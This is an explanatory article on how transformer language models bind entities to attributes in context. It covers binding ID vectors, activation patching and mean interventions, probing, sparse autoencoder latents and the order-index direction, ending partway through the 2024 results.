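# How language models bind entities to attributes: binding ID vectors, retrieval mechanisms and dense latents

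## The binding problem and the tools for studying it

Variable binding is the task of tracking which attributes go with which entities in a text. In the passage "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", the entities are Alice and Bob, and the attributes are France and Thailand. To answer "Which country does Bob live in?", a language model's internal state must tie Thailand to Bob and France to Alice. Representing only the four names is not enough, because the same names appear in a passage where Alice lives in Thailand and Bob lives in France, and there the right answer is France.

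A language model could store a pairing in its weights, which training sets and which stay the same for every text, or in its activations, which it computes afresh for each text. The weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, because it holds in every text. But Bob's home can differ from one text to the next, so the model has to keep it in its activations. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) draws this contrast between recalling facts and binding, and its main test requires both. The test's text places each person in the capital of some country, such as Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question asks for the city. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to get Bob's country from its activations and the name of the capital from its weights.

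### Why a sum of features is ambiguous

An activation vector is a list of numbers, and the simplest way to represent several things in one vector is to give each its own vector and add them. A scene with a green square and a blue circle becomes green + square + blue + circle. A scene with a green circle and a blue square becomes green + circle + blue + square, which is the same vector because the order of addition doesn't matter. One can tell from this vector that something is green and something is square, but not whether the green thing is the square.

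The binding problem is much older than language models. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work on early neural networks in 1961, and neuroscientists have argued about it since. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) mentions one solution, a separate feature for every combination, such as one for green squares and another for green circles. This works, but it takes many more features. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 features if each colour and shape has its own, and 64 if each combination does. A thousand names and two hundred countries would need 200,000 features for the relation "lives in" alone.

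In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a general challenge to neural networks. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind that can think one thing can also think closely related things, and that symbols with parts explain this while networks of connected units do not. A network might represent "John loves Mary" with the features "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". If it also represents "Bill hates Sally" this way, the pooled features fit equally well with John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. A separate feature for each full pairing would avoid the ambiguity, but would require about as many features as a language has sentences.

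*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) presents what became the classic solution to the binding problem. Smolensky says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. It represents a filler as a vector *f* and a role as a vector *r*, and binds them by multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r*. The products form a grid, the tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

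For example, suppose colours are fillers and shapes are roles, with green and square both represented by (1, 0) and blue and circle both by (0, 1). Then green ⊗ square is a 2×2 grid with a 1 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and blue ⊗ circle has its only 1 in the bottom right cell. The sum of the two grids represents the scene with a green square and a blue circle. The scene with a blue square and a green circle has its 1s in the other two cells.

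| | Green square, blue circle: square | circle | row sum | Green circle, blue square: square | circle | row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **green** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **blue** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **column sum** | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 1 | |

The row sums count the colours and the column sums count the shapes. Both are the same in the two scenes, and they give the same information as the plain sum of features: one green thing, one blue thing, one square and one circle. Only the cells inside the grid differ. Multiplying a grid by the vector for square reads back the square's colour, which is (1, 0), or green, for the first grid and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

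Exact recovery requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. The roles must also distinguish one object from another, which a label for the kind of feature does not do. Smolensky mentions the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, with "first position" and "second position" as the roles. Adding *ax* to *by* gives the same result as adding *ay* to *bx*, since both sums contain *a* and *b* in first position and *x* and *y* in second. The coloured shapes would have the same problem if the roles were "colour" and "shape".

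The grid can also be large, because its number of cells is the product of the two vector lengths. Two vectors of a thousand numbers each make a grid of a million cells.

### Token positions, the residual stream and attention

The language models in this research are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, which depends only on the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because layers only add to the vector, different layers can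 store different information in different sets of directions, called subspaces, and that information stays until another layer cancels it.

Information passes between tokens only through attention. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head does the following at a given token:

1. It multiplies the residual stream vector at that token by one weight matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every token by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each.
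2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so a key that closely matches the query gets most of the weight.
3. It sums the values according to those weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the token where it started.

Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing where to copy from (queries and keys) is separate from choosing what to copy (values).

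Suppose that, at the end of the question about Bob, one head fetches the answer directly from the country tokens. Its query must match the key at "Thailand" and not the key at "France". But each key comes from the vector at its own token, and both vectors initially represented only the name of a country, so an earlier step must have added information about Bob, or the pair he belongs to, to the "Thailand" vector. This is possible because Thailand comes after Bob in the passage. Information can't flow the other way, since a token in these models can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the example of "Tim loves tea", where nothing about tea can reach the vector at "Tim". According to the paper, earlier studies found that models collect the information about a group of entities on the group's last token.

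Giving each token its own vector solves part of the problem, because the vectors for France and Thailand are not added together. The model still has to link the separate vectors, which is a simpler task than the one Smolensky's grid was built for. It could add the same mark to the vectors for Bob and Thailand, and a different mark to those for Alice and France. The binding ID vectors that Feng and Steinhardt report are marks of this sort. Adding marks would not work if everything shared one vector, because the sum would contain the same two entities, two attributes and two copies of each mark however they were paired.

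Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much the separation helps, though in images rather than text. They used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, with one more token that summarises the whole image. Each test image contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 36 possible combinations of six colours and six shapes. The full list of which combinations were present contained 39.9 bits of information. To see how much of this the model's vectors contained, they trained probes, which are small separate models that predict some property from activations. The best probe on the summary token recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%), and a probe with access to all the patch tokens recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%).

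The summary token has to represent many objects in one vector. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, recovered 5.7 bits of binding information from it. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of numbers, recovered 17.9 bits, nearly as much as a deep network. So most of the recoverable binding information in the vector is in products of its numbers. This resembles Smolensky's tensor product, although Huang and colleagues do not show that the model computes one. Binding is also easier in an image than in a sentence, because a patch that falls on a green square has the colour and the shape in one place from the start, whereas Bob and Thailand are several words apart.

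### Activation patching

A probe finds information that an outsider can extract, and Huang and colleagues say plainly that their measurements do not show whether the vision transformer uses it. To find out what a model uses, one has to change something inside it and watch the output. The standard way is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. On the opening passage, with the procedure that Feng and Steinhardt use, it goes like this:

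1. Run the model on the target text, "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", and save the activations at every token.
2. Run the same model on a source text, say "Carol lives in Italy. Dave lives in Egypt.", and save those activations too.
3. Take the target's activations and replace the ones at "France", in all layers, with the ones at "Italy" from the source. Leave the activations at every other token as they were.
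4. Ask about Alice and about Bob, with the altered activations in place, and compare the answers with those from the unaltered run.

In the last part of step 3, Feng and Steinhardt freeze the activations at later tokens. Otherwise, a change at "France" would spread to the tokens after it, including "Bob" and "Thailand". They want to test what one token stores, separately from its effect on later activations.

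If the model still answers France for Alice, the activations at that token play no part in the answer. If it answers Italy for Alice and still answers Thailand for Bob, the patched vector has carried a country across, and the model assigns that country to Alice even though it came from a text about Carol. The link between person and country therefore cannot depend on Carol's name. It must depend either on something that Carol's Italy and Alice's France share, such as a mark for "first pair", or on the token's position in the passage, which the patch did not change. Distinguishing these two explanations requires a further experiment.

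Patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, so the results depend on the source text. If the source text were "Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France.", both texts would contain the same words, and moving the vector at "France" from one to the other would not carry over a new country. It would carry over only what had changed about France, which is that it now belongs to Bob and comes second. An experiment with this pair of texts cannot separate those two changes. The results also apply directly only to the kind of text in the experiment.

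The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two cases. Patching activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from the failing run into the good one shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results. When an output needs both of two components, restoring one alone does nothing, but spoiling either one breaks the output. When either component is enough, restoring one restores the output, but spoiling one does nothing. For example, if a model could find Bob's country by two independent routes, a researcher who spoiled one route at a time would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Something similar happens in some models with backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does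 a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Decodable information and used information

Probing is the oldest of these tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of studies, at its height between 2016 and 2019, that tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be extracted from a layer's activations. These studies found a large amount of information in the networks but did not establish how much of it the networks used. A network can ignore information that a probe extracts, and it can use information that a probe misses.

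Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this by probing and patching the same tokens in a vision transformer that they trained to count the objects in an image. In the final layers, a linear probe could decode the count from the tokens that covered objects with accuracy above 90%, yet patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object tokens, but patching them did change the answer. For example, moving the vector of one object from a two-object image into a one-object image made the model answer "two". Probes could decode the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching that token had an effect only in the final layers.

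This is a small model on an artificial task, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the pattern preliminary, but the lesson for method does not depend on that explanation. A probe that reads "second pair" from the vector at "Thailand" shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it when answering a question about Bob. The direction a probe finds can also mislead. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target, but interventions along the probes' directions failed to change the network's output as they should have. This happened in a toy transformer even when the probes were trained on every possible example. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed the same test when the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on interventions rather than by decoding accuracy.

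### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a researcher to name the property in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Given an activation *x*, an encoder computes a long list *f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make *x̂* close to *x* while keeping *f* sparse. Each entry of *f* is a latent, and the corresponding column of *V* is its direction in activation space. Ideally a latent has one fixed meaning, like the latent in Anthropic's Claude that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

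Models also don't necessarily use the information that can be decoded from their latents. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE latents. They ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Two latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, against 6% for latents that ranked high only on similarity to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed to about 12% against 8.5% when they ranked the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

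A latent's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. Training rewards sparsity, but SAEs also learn many latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Some of the dense latents they describe, called context-binding latents, seem to stand for different concepts in different texts.

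## 2023: binding ID vectors

If patching Italy from Carol's passage into Alice's makes the model name Italy as Alice's country, something other than Carol's name must link the country to the person. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the person and the country share an abstract label, a binding ID, and that the model finds Bob's country by looking for the country with Bob's ID. The IDs do not depend on the words, so the first pair in any passage of this kind gets the same ID, whether it is Alice and France or Carol and Italy.

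### The hypothesis

Number the pairs from 0, so that Alice and France are pair 0 and Bob and Thailand are pair 1. The hypothesis then has three parts:

1. The activations at the entity of pair k encode the entity e and the number k. Feng and Steinhardt write them as Γ_E(e, k).
2. The activations at the attribute of pair k encode the attribute a and the number k. They write these as Γ_A(a, k).
3. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches the entity's.

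The binding functions Γ_E and Γ_A each take a word and a number and return the activations at that word's token in every layer. The claim is that nothing in these activations affects the model's answers except the word and the number. If so, replacing the activations at "Alice" with those from any other passage in which Alice comes first would not change the answers.

The hypothesis also makes predictions about combinations that no passage would produce. If a researcher combines Γ_E(Alice, 0), Γ_E(Bob, 1), Γ_A(France, 1) and Γ_A(Thailand, 0), the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, because those pairs have matching IDs.

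None of this settles what kind of function Γ is. Feng and Steinhardt suggest a simple one, in which the model adds a vector for the ID to a vector for the word:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) are content vectors, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the binding ID vectors for the entity and the attribute. Together, b_E(k) and b_A(k) make up one ID. They need not be equal, as long as later layers can match b_E(1) with b_A(1) rather than b_A(0). Unlike Smolensky's tensor product, the sum has the same number of dimensions as the vectors added. It is also easy to edit, because a researcher who knows the ID vector can subtract it and add a different one.

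### Swapping and moving activations

Most of the experiments use LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with about 30 billion parameters, and a task called CAPITALS, in which the model names the capital city where a person lives. Each prompt describes two people and ends just before the city. The names and countries are all single tokens. For each measurement, the researchers drew 100 passages at random and asked about every person in them. They noticed that the token right after a name also carries information about the name's pairing, so they treat the activations at both tokens as the entity's.

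If the hypothesis is right, the activations at each token are self-contained, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. To test it, they ran the model on two passages with different people and countries, patched the activations at one entity, one attribute, or both from the source passage into the target passage, and then asked about all four people. After they patched the first country, the model gave the new country's capital for the first person and the same answer as before for the second. After they patched the first person and the first country together, the model gave the new capital for the new person. For the person whose activations they had overwritten, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidate cities.

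This is evidence against the natural alternative that the vector at "France" stores the name Alice, because the vector for Italy would then have carried Carol's name.

It does not rule out position, though, since patching leaves every vector in its old place. Feng and Steinhardt therefore moved the activations without changing them, which is possible because of how these models represent position. LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which leave the residual stream alone. Instead, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on the position of the token. The score that a token at position m gives to a token at position n is

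(R_m W_q x_m) · (R_n W_k x_n)

where x_m and x_n are the residual stream vectors, W_q and W_k are the matrices that make queries and keys, and R_m and R_n are the rotations. If a researcher replaces R_n with the rotation for another position, every head scores the vector as if it stood there, and x_n stays as it was.

The researchers used this technique to move the two names towards and past each other, a step at a time, until they had traded places. They did the same with the two countries. If the model paired names with countries by token position, its answers should have reversed by the end. The probabilities hardly changed when the names moved and drifted a little when the countries moved, but the model still paired each person with the original country. Feng and Steinhardt call this property position independence.

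The researchers interpret the drift as a bias in favour of later tokens. A country that moves later in the passage gains probability whichever person the question is about. A likely cause is that RoPE tends to weaken attention to distant tokens, which favours the country nearer the question, though the researchers did not try to predict the size of the bias from the details of RoPE. The bias is easy to remove without knowing the right answers, either by subtracting each country's average score over both questions or by assigning all the countries the same position. Since neither correction uses the pairing, a model that answers correctly afterwards must have got the pairing from its activations. This seems right, because a bonus that Thailand receives in every question cannot indicate who lives there.

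Their accuracy figures include this kind of correction. For each position in the list (first country, second country), they subtract the median log probability of the answer in that position, taken over all passages and questions. An answer counts as correct if its corrected log probability is higher than those of the answers that go with the passage's other attributes. This measure, median-calibrated accuracy, is more lenient than checking whether the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary is right.

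In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply the binding ID mechanism. Factorizability makes it possible to construct the binding functions. For example, Γ_E(Alice, 1) can be the activations saved at Alice's name in any passage where she comes second. Position independence then allows the saved activations to be rearranged freely, so the model's answer can depend only on whether the binding ID numbers of the entity and attribute match.

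The argument does not establish what the number k represents. In every passage, k matches the pair's place in the order. The RoPE experiment shows that the model does not depend on the tokens' positions when it answers, but the model could still have recorded "first" and "second" in the activations while reading. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) supports the view that the IDs encode order.

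### Mean interventions

The additive form needs a more precise test, because patching replaces the content and the ID together. Feng and Steinhardt wanted to change the ID and leave the content alone. They could not observe b_A(k) directly, since activations contain only the sum f_A(a) + b_A(k), but they could estimate the difference between two ID vectors. If the same country appears first in one passage and second in another, then

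Γ_A(a, 1) − Γ_A(a, 0) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

because the content vector f_A(a) cancels. They call this difference Δ_A(1), and Δ_E(1) is the corresponding difference for entities. To estimate it they sampled 500 passages, averaged the activations at the second country and subtracted the average at the first country. With random countries in both places, the content averages out even though the individual passages do not match.

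In the attribute mean intervention, they then added Δ_A(1) to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. If the additive form is correct, each country keeps its content and takes on the other's ID.

In a two-dimensional toy model, the first number in each vector represents the word and the second represents the ID. Pair 0 has ID 1, so Alice is (1, 1) and France is (5, 1). Pair 1 has ID 3, so Bob is (2, 3) and Thailand is (7, 3). The toy model answers a question about a person by finding the country with the same second number.

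To estimate the difference vector, take this passage and one in which the two countries have traded places. The vectors at the first country are (5, 1) and (7, 1), which average to (6, 1). The vectors at the second country are (7, 3) and (5, 3), which average to (6, 3). Subtracting gives (0, 2), with no trace of either country. In this toy the entities have the same difference vector, so the interventions work out like this:

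| Intervention | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Alice's match | Bob's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (2, 3) | (7, 3) | France | Thailand |
| Countries | (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (2, 3) | (7, 1) | Thailand | France |
| People | (1, 3) | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (7, 3) | Thailand | France |
| Both | (1, 3) | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (7, 1) | France | Thailand |

Changing one side breaks both matches and creates two new ones, so the answers reverse. The answers return to normal when both sides are changed, because each pair still matches. Alice and France, for example, now both have a 3 instead of a 1.

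LLaMA-30b behaved the same way. The figures below give accuracy against the original passage, so a score of 0 means the model gave the other person's city every time.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries (attribute) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People (entity) | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
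| Random vectors, people | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The scores near zero mean that the model still had a clear pairing, but the opposite one. If the intervention had merely damaged the model's record of the pairs, the model would have guessed between the two cities and scored about 0.5. The recovery in the fourth row is hard to explain unless each intervention reverses the pairing, since two disturbances would normally do more harm than one.

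The random vectors had the same length as the difference vectors but pointed in random directions. Results with them show that a disturbance of that size does no harm in general. But the random vectors are a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that matters.

In a harder version of the task, the question adds facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the larger LLaMA-65b. Its accuracy on the two questions was 0.73 and 0.79 without intervention, between 0.24 and 0.28 after an intervention on one side, and 0.71 and 0.77 after an intervention on both. With only two competing answers, a full reversal would turn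 0.73 into 0.27, which is close to the observed result. So the changed pairing carried through the later steps of reasoning.

They also tried statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", where any two of the name, the country and the hobby determine the third. They used two statements that shared one term and asked for one of the other two terms, in all six possible arrangements. Accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 after intervening on one side and at least 0.99 after intervening on both.

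### The space between the IDs

If binding IDs are vectors, one can ask what happens halfway between two of them, or beyond them. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt first erased the distinction between two pairs by subtracting the difference vectors from the second pair. Both people then had ID 0, as did both countries, and accuracy fell to chance. They then added a new candidate ID to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. They built the candidates from the two difference vectors Δ(1) and Δ(2), which they had estimated from passages with three pairs:

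h(η, ν) = η Δ(1) + ν Δ(2)

The numbers η and ν set how much of each vector goes into the mixture, and each candidate uses the same η and ν for the entity and the attribute. This experiment used LLaMA-13b to keep costs down.

Feng and Steinhardt kept one pair's ID fixed and varied the other's over a grid of values. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two IDs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. IDs unlike any the model had produced itself also worked, including mixtures with negative coefficients and points well outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the IDs lie in a continuous binding subspace in which distance determines how easily the model can tell two IDs apart. In the toy example, this would mean that 1 and 3 could become 1 and −4 without trouble, while 1 and 1.1 would be too close.

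They suggest that attention heads might do the comparing, because a head scores a query against a key by taking their dot product, which can act as a measure of similarity. They did not look for the heads, so this is a guess. The experiment covers only one plane in a very large space, with two pairs at a time, and does not measure how many distinct IDs the subspace can hold.

### Model size

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the mean interventions on models of various sizes from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a series of open research models. This time they used three pairs and shifted each ID by one, with the last wrapping round to the first. Shifting the people's IDs should match each person with the next country in the list, and shifting the countries' IDs should match each person with the previous one. The answers followed these predictions more closely as the models got larger. According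 to the paper, every sufficiently large model in both families uses binding IDs and the small ones do not. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models can be easier to interpret, contrary to a common intuition, and speculated that models converge on similar representations as they grow.

Later work complicates the link with size. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the number of pairs at which a model's recall accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, this number was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 respectively, so a 29-fold increase in size brought hardly any improvement. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 pairs at half a billion parameters to 24, the most the test allowed, at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7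 billion.

In finer measurements on eleven models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the number of parameters. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the models' answers, not their internal vectors, so their results do not contradict the claim that interventions work better in larger models. But a model with clean binding IDs for three pairs can apparently still fail on seven pairs.

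A small model can develop binding IDs if it trains only on binding. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on sequences of five tokens: an entity, its attribute, a second entity, its attribute, and one of the two entities again. The model had to produce the matching attribute. After training on varied data, swapping the estimated binding IDs flipped the answer in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when each token kept a single role throughout training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

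A network without attention, which received the whole sequence as one long vector, also reached 100%. Li and Webb attribute the mechanism to the diversity of the data, not to the architecture, and leave open how such a network carries out the computation. A flip rate shows that an averaged vector controls the pairing, but two networks could pass that test while computing the pairing in quite different ways.

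### Transfer between tasks

The CAPITALS passages put each person and their country in the same sentence, so the IDs might be a by-product of grammar. To check this, Feng and Steinhardt tried other tasks, including PARALLEL, which lists all the people before any of the countries, and SHAPES, in which the entities are colours and the attributes are shapes.

They also tested whether ID vectors from one task work in another. They took CAPITALS passages with three pairs, erased the IDs as before, and put in difference vectors estimated from a different task. If the vectors were specific to the task, accuracy should have stayed at chance (0.33).

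| Source of the vectors | A typical passage | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| BIOS | A short biography of each person | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors (IDs stay erased) | none | 0.30 |
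| Random vectors | none | 0.31 |

Vectors from the same task restored accuracy only to 0.88, so 0.88 is the baseline for the others. Vectors from PARALLEL did almost as well, and those from SHAPES still had most of the effect, even though its passages contain no people or places. BIOS did much worse. Its attributes are whole sentences, and the researchers had expected interventions on them to fail because the interventions change only the first token of each description.

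Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model may reserve the same subspace for binding in every task. The transfer results fit that idea, but all five tasks present their pairs in a list, so a general code for list position would transfer equally well.

### Where the mechanism stops

All these passages are short, come from fixed templates and have at most three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use longer lists and find that retrieval by order index alone becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. They also object that the 2023 analysis covers only questions about the last item in each group. That is true of CAPITALS, where the question names the person and asks for the place, but SHAPES and some of the three-term questions ask for the first item.

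The pairs also never change. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used passages in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then tells the reader to swap the two. Their patching experiments on four Gemma and Llama models suggest that the model leaves the original IDs where they are and redirects the lookup when the question comes, rather than rewriting the pairs as soon as it reads about the swap. The information about the sock went to the answer directly from where the passage first mentioned it, while the information about the boxes passed through the sentence about the swap.

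In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. Changing the binding ID inside the relevant heads shifted the model's attention to the other object. The ID was visible in both queries and keys in Gemma, but mainly in keys in Llama. The IDs persist after a change of state, but the model needs additional steps to use them.

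Feng and Steinhardt report one clear exception, a multiple-choice task in which the options come before the question. The prompt might list "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then give a film review, and the model has to reply with the letter that fits the review. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so they used tulu-13b, which had been further trained to follow instructions.

They ran a second prompt with the letters exchanged, so "Negative" still came first but now had the letter A. They then copied activations from the ends of its option lines into the first prompt. Copying only the last piece of each option word and the white space after it was enough to change the model's answers almost completely. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, and "Negative" was the first option in both, so the patch should have done nothing if the activations stored only the option and a binding ID. They must have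 stored the letter as well. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, in which the model stores the label itself with the option, without an abstract ID linking the two. The factorizability test ruled this out for CAPITALS.

More recent models use a different method to answer multiple-choice questions in the usual format, where the options follow the question. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, the probes could already predict which option the model would choose, but they could predict that option's letter only later, near the point where the model answers.

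To separate the option from its letter, they shuffled the letters and kept the options in the same order. Probes at the end of the options could still find the position of the chosen option, but not its letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and then look up its letter. Their prompts put the question before the options, which probably matters. A model that has already seen the question can judge each option as it reads it, whereas tulu-13b had to store every option with its letter before it knew the question.

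### Binding between images and text

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, asked whether binding IDs also link things in a picture to words in a text. They studied LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model in which a vision encoder turns an image into patch tokens, which a language model then processes along with the text.

In their Shapes task, which differs from the SHAPES task above, the image shows two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, and the question asks what the sphere contains. The text never mentions spheres, so the model has to connect the patches that show the sphere with the words "green object", and those words with the letter P.

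The researchers adapted the three tests from 2023. To test factorizability, they replaced the patches of the first object with those of a new object from another image, then asked about the new object. Before the replacement, the model had no clear preference between the two items (mean log probabilities of −12.12 for the first item and −11.61 for the second). Afterwards, it strongly preferred the first item (−9.41 against −13.23), which had belonged to the old object, even though the new object's colour didn't match the text. The model also kept giving the right item when the researchers used the RoPE technique to swap the two objects' positions.

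For the mean interventions, Saravanan and colleagues estimated the difference vectors from a separate set of images and texts with other shapes, colours and letters. Swapping the objects' IDs cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 for the first object and 0.05 for the second. Swapping the items' IDs instead cut it to 0.05 and 0.00. Accuracy was 1.00 and 0.95 when both were swapped, and random vectors did not change accuracy.

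Exchanging the IDs of the colour words also changed nothing. The researchers expected this, since the IDs of the sphere and its letter still match whatever happens to the ID of "green". But the result would be the same if the colour words had no IDs, or if the model had finished using them before it reached the question. The evidence for shared IDs is therefore strong for the objects and their letters but weaker for the colour words that connect them. The study covers one model and two objects in fixed places.

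Other research suggests that the IDs in these models come from the positions of objects in the image. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind features using a spatial index that does not depend on what the objects are, and traced the models' binding errors to failures of this index. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the ordering signal comes mainly from the vision encoder, with a weaker signal from the language model. Strengthening these signals corrected binding errors on natural images.

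## 2024: the order code, the binding subspace and the attention heads

Feng and Steinhardt numbered their binding IDs by the order of the pairs but did not look for these numbers in the activations. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui asked whether a model stores a group's order index (0 for the first group, 1 for the second) and whether changing the stored index changes the answer.

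### The direction that encodes order

Their main task tests entity tracking. Each passage puts seven objects in seven boxes, in clauses like "the lamp is in Box T", and ends with an unfinished statement like "Box T contains the", which the model has to complete with the object. The boxes are the entities and the objects are the attributes.

Dai and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 passages and saved the residual stream at the box letter in the final statement. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8 of 32, the vectors lined up by order index along the first of these directions, from boxes that came first in their passages at one end to boxes that came seventh at the other. The vectors did not line up this way in the early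 and late layers.

PCA, which receives no labels, found a direction that predicted the order index almost perfectly. When the researchers used a method that takes the order index as its target, its first direction predicted the index about as well.

To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited the vector for the first box on the list and left everything else alone:

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

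Here x is the vector at the box letter, and B reads off its coordinates along the first two PCA directions. The vector v is a step of fixed size along the order direction, β is the number of steps (0 to 6), and α sets the strength of the edit. In one passage, the question asked about the box with the coffee, which was the first box. The edits changed the answer as follows:

| Steps added | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
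|---|---|---|
| No edit | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The model behaves as if the question were about a box further down the list. The one miss, at step 3, repeats the neighbouring object. In the three sample passages printed for this task, 15 of the 18 edited answers match the object expected from the step count, and the other three are neighbours of the correct object. According to the researchers, the misses occur because each order index covers a stretch of the direction, not a single point, so a fixed step can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it.

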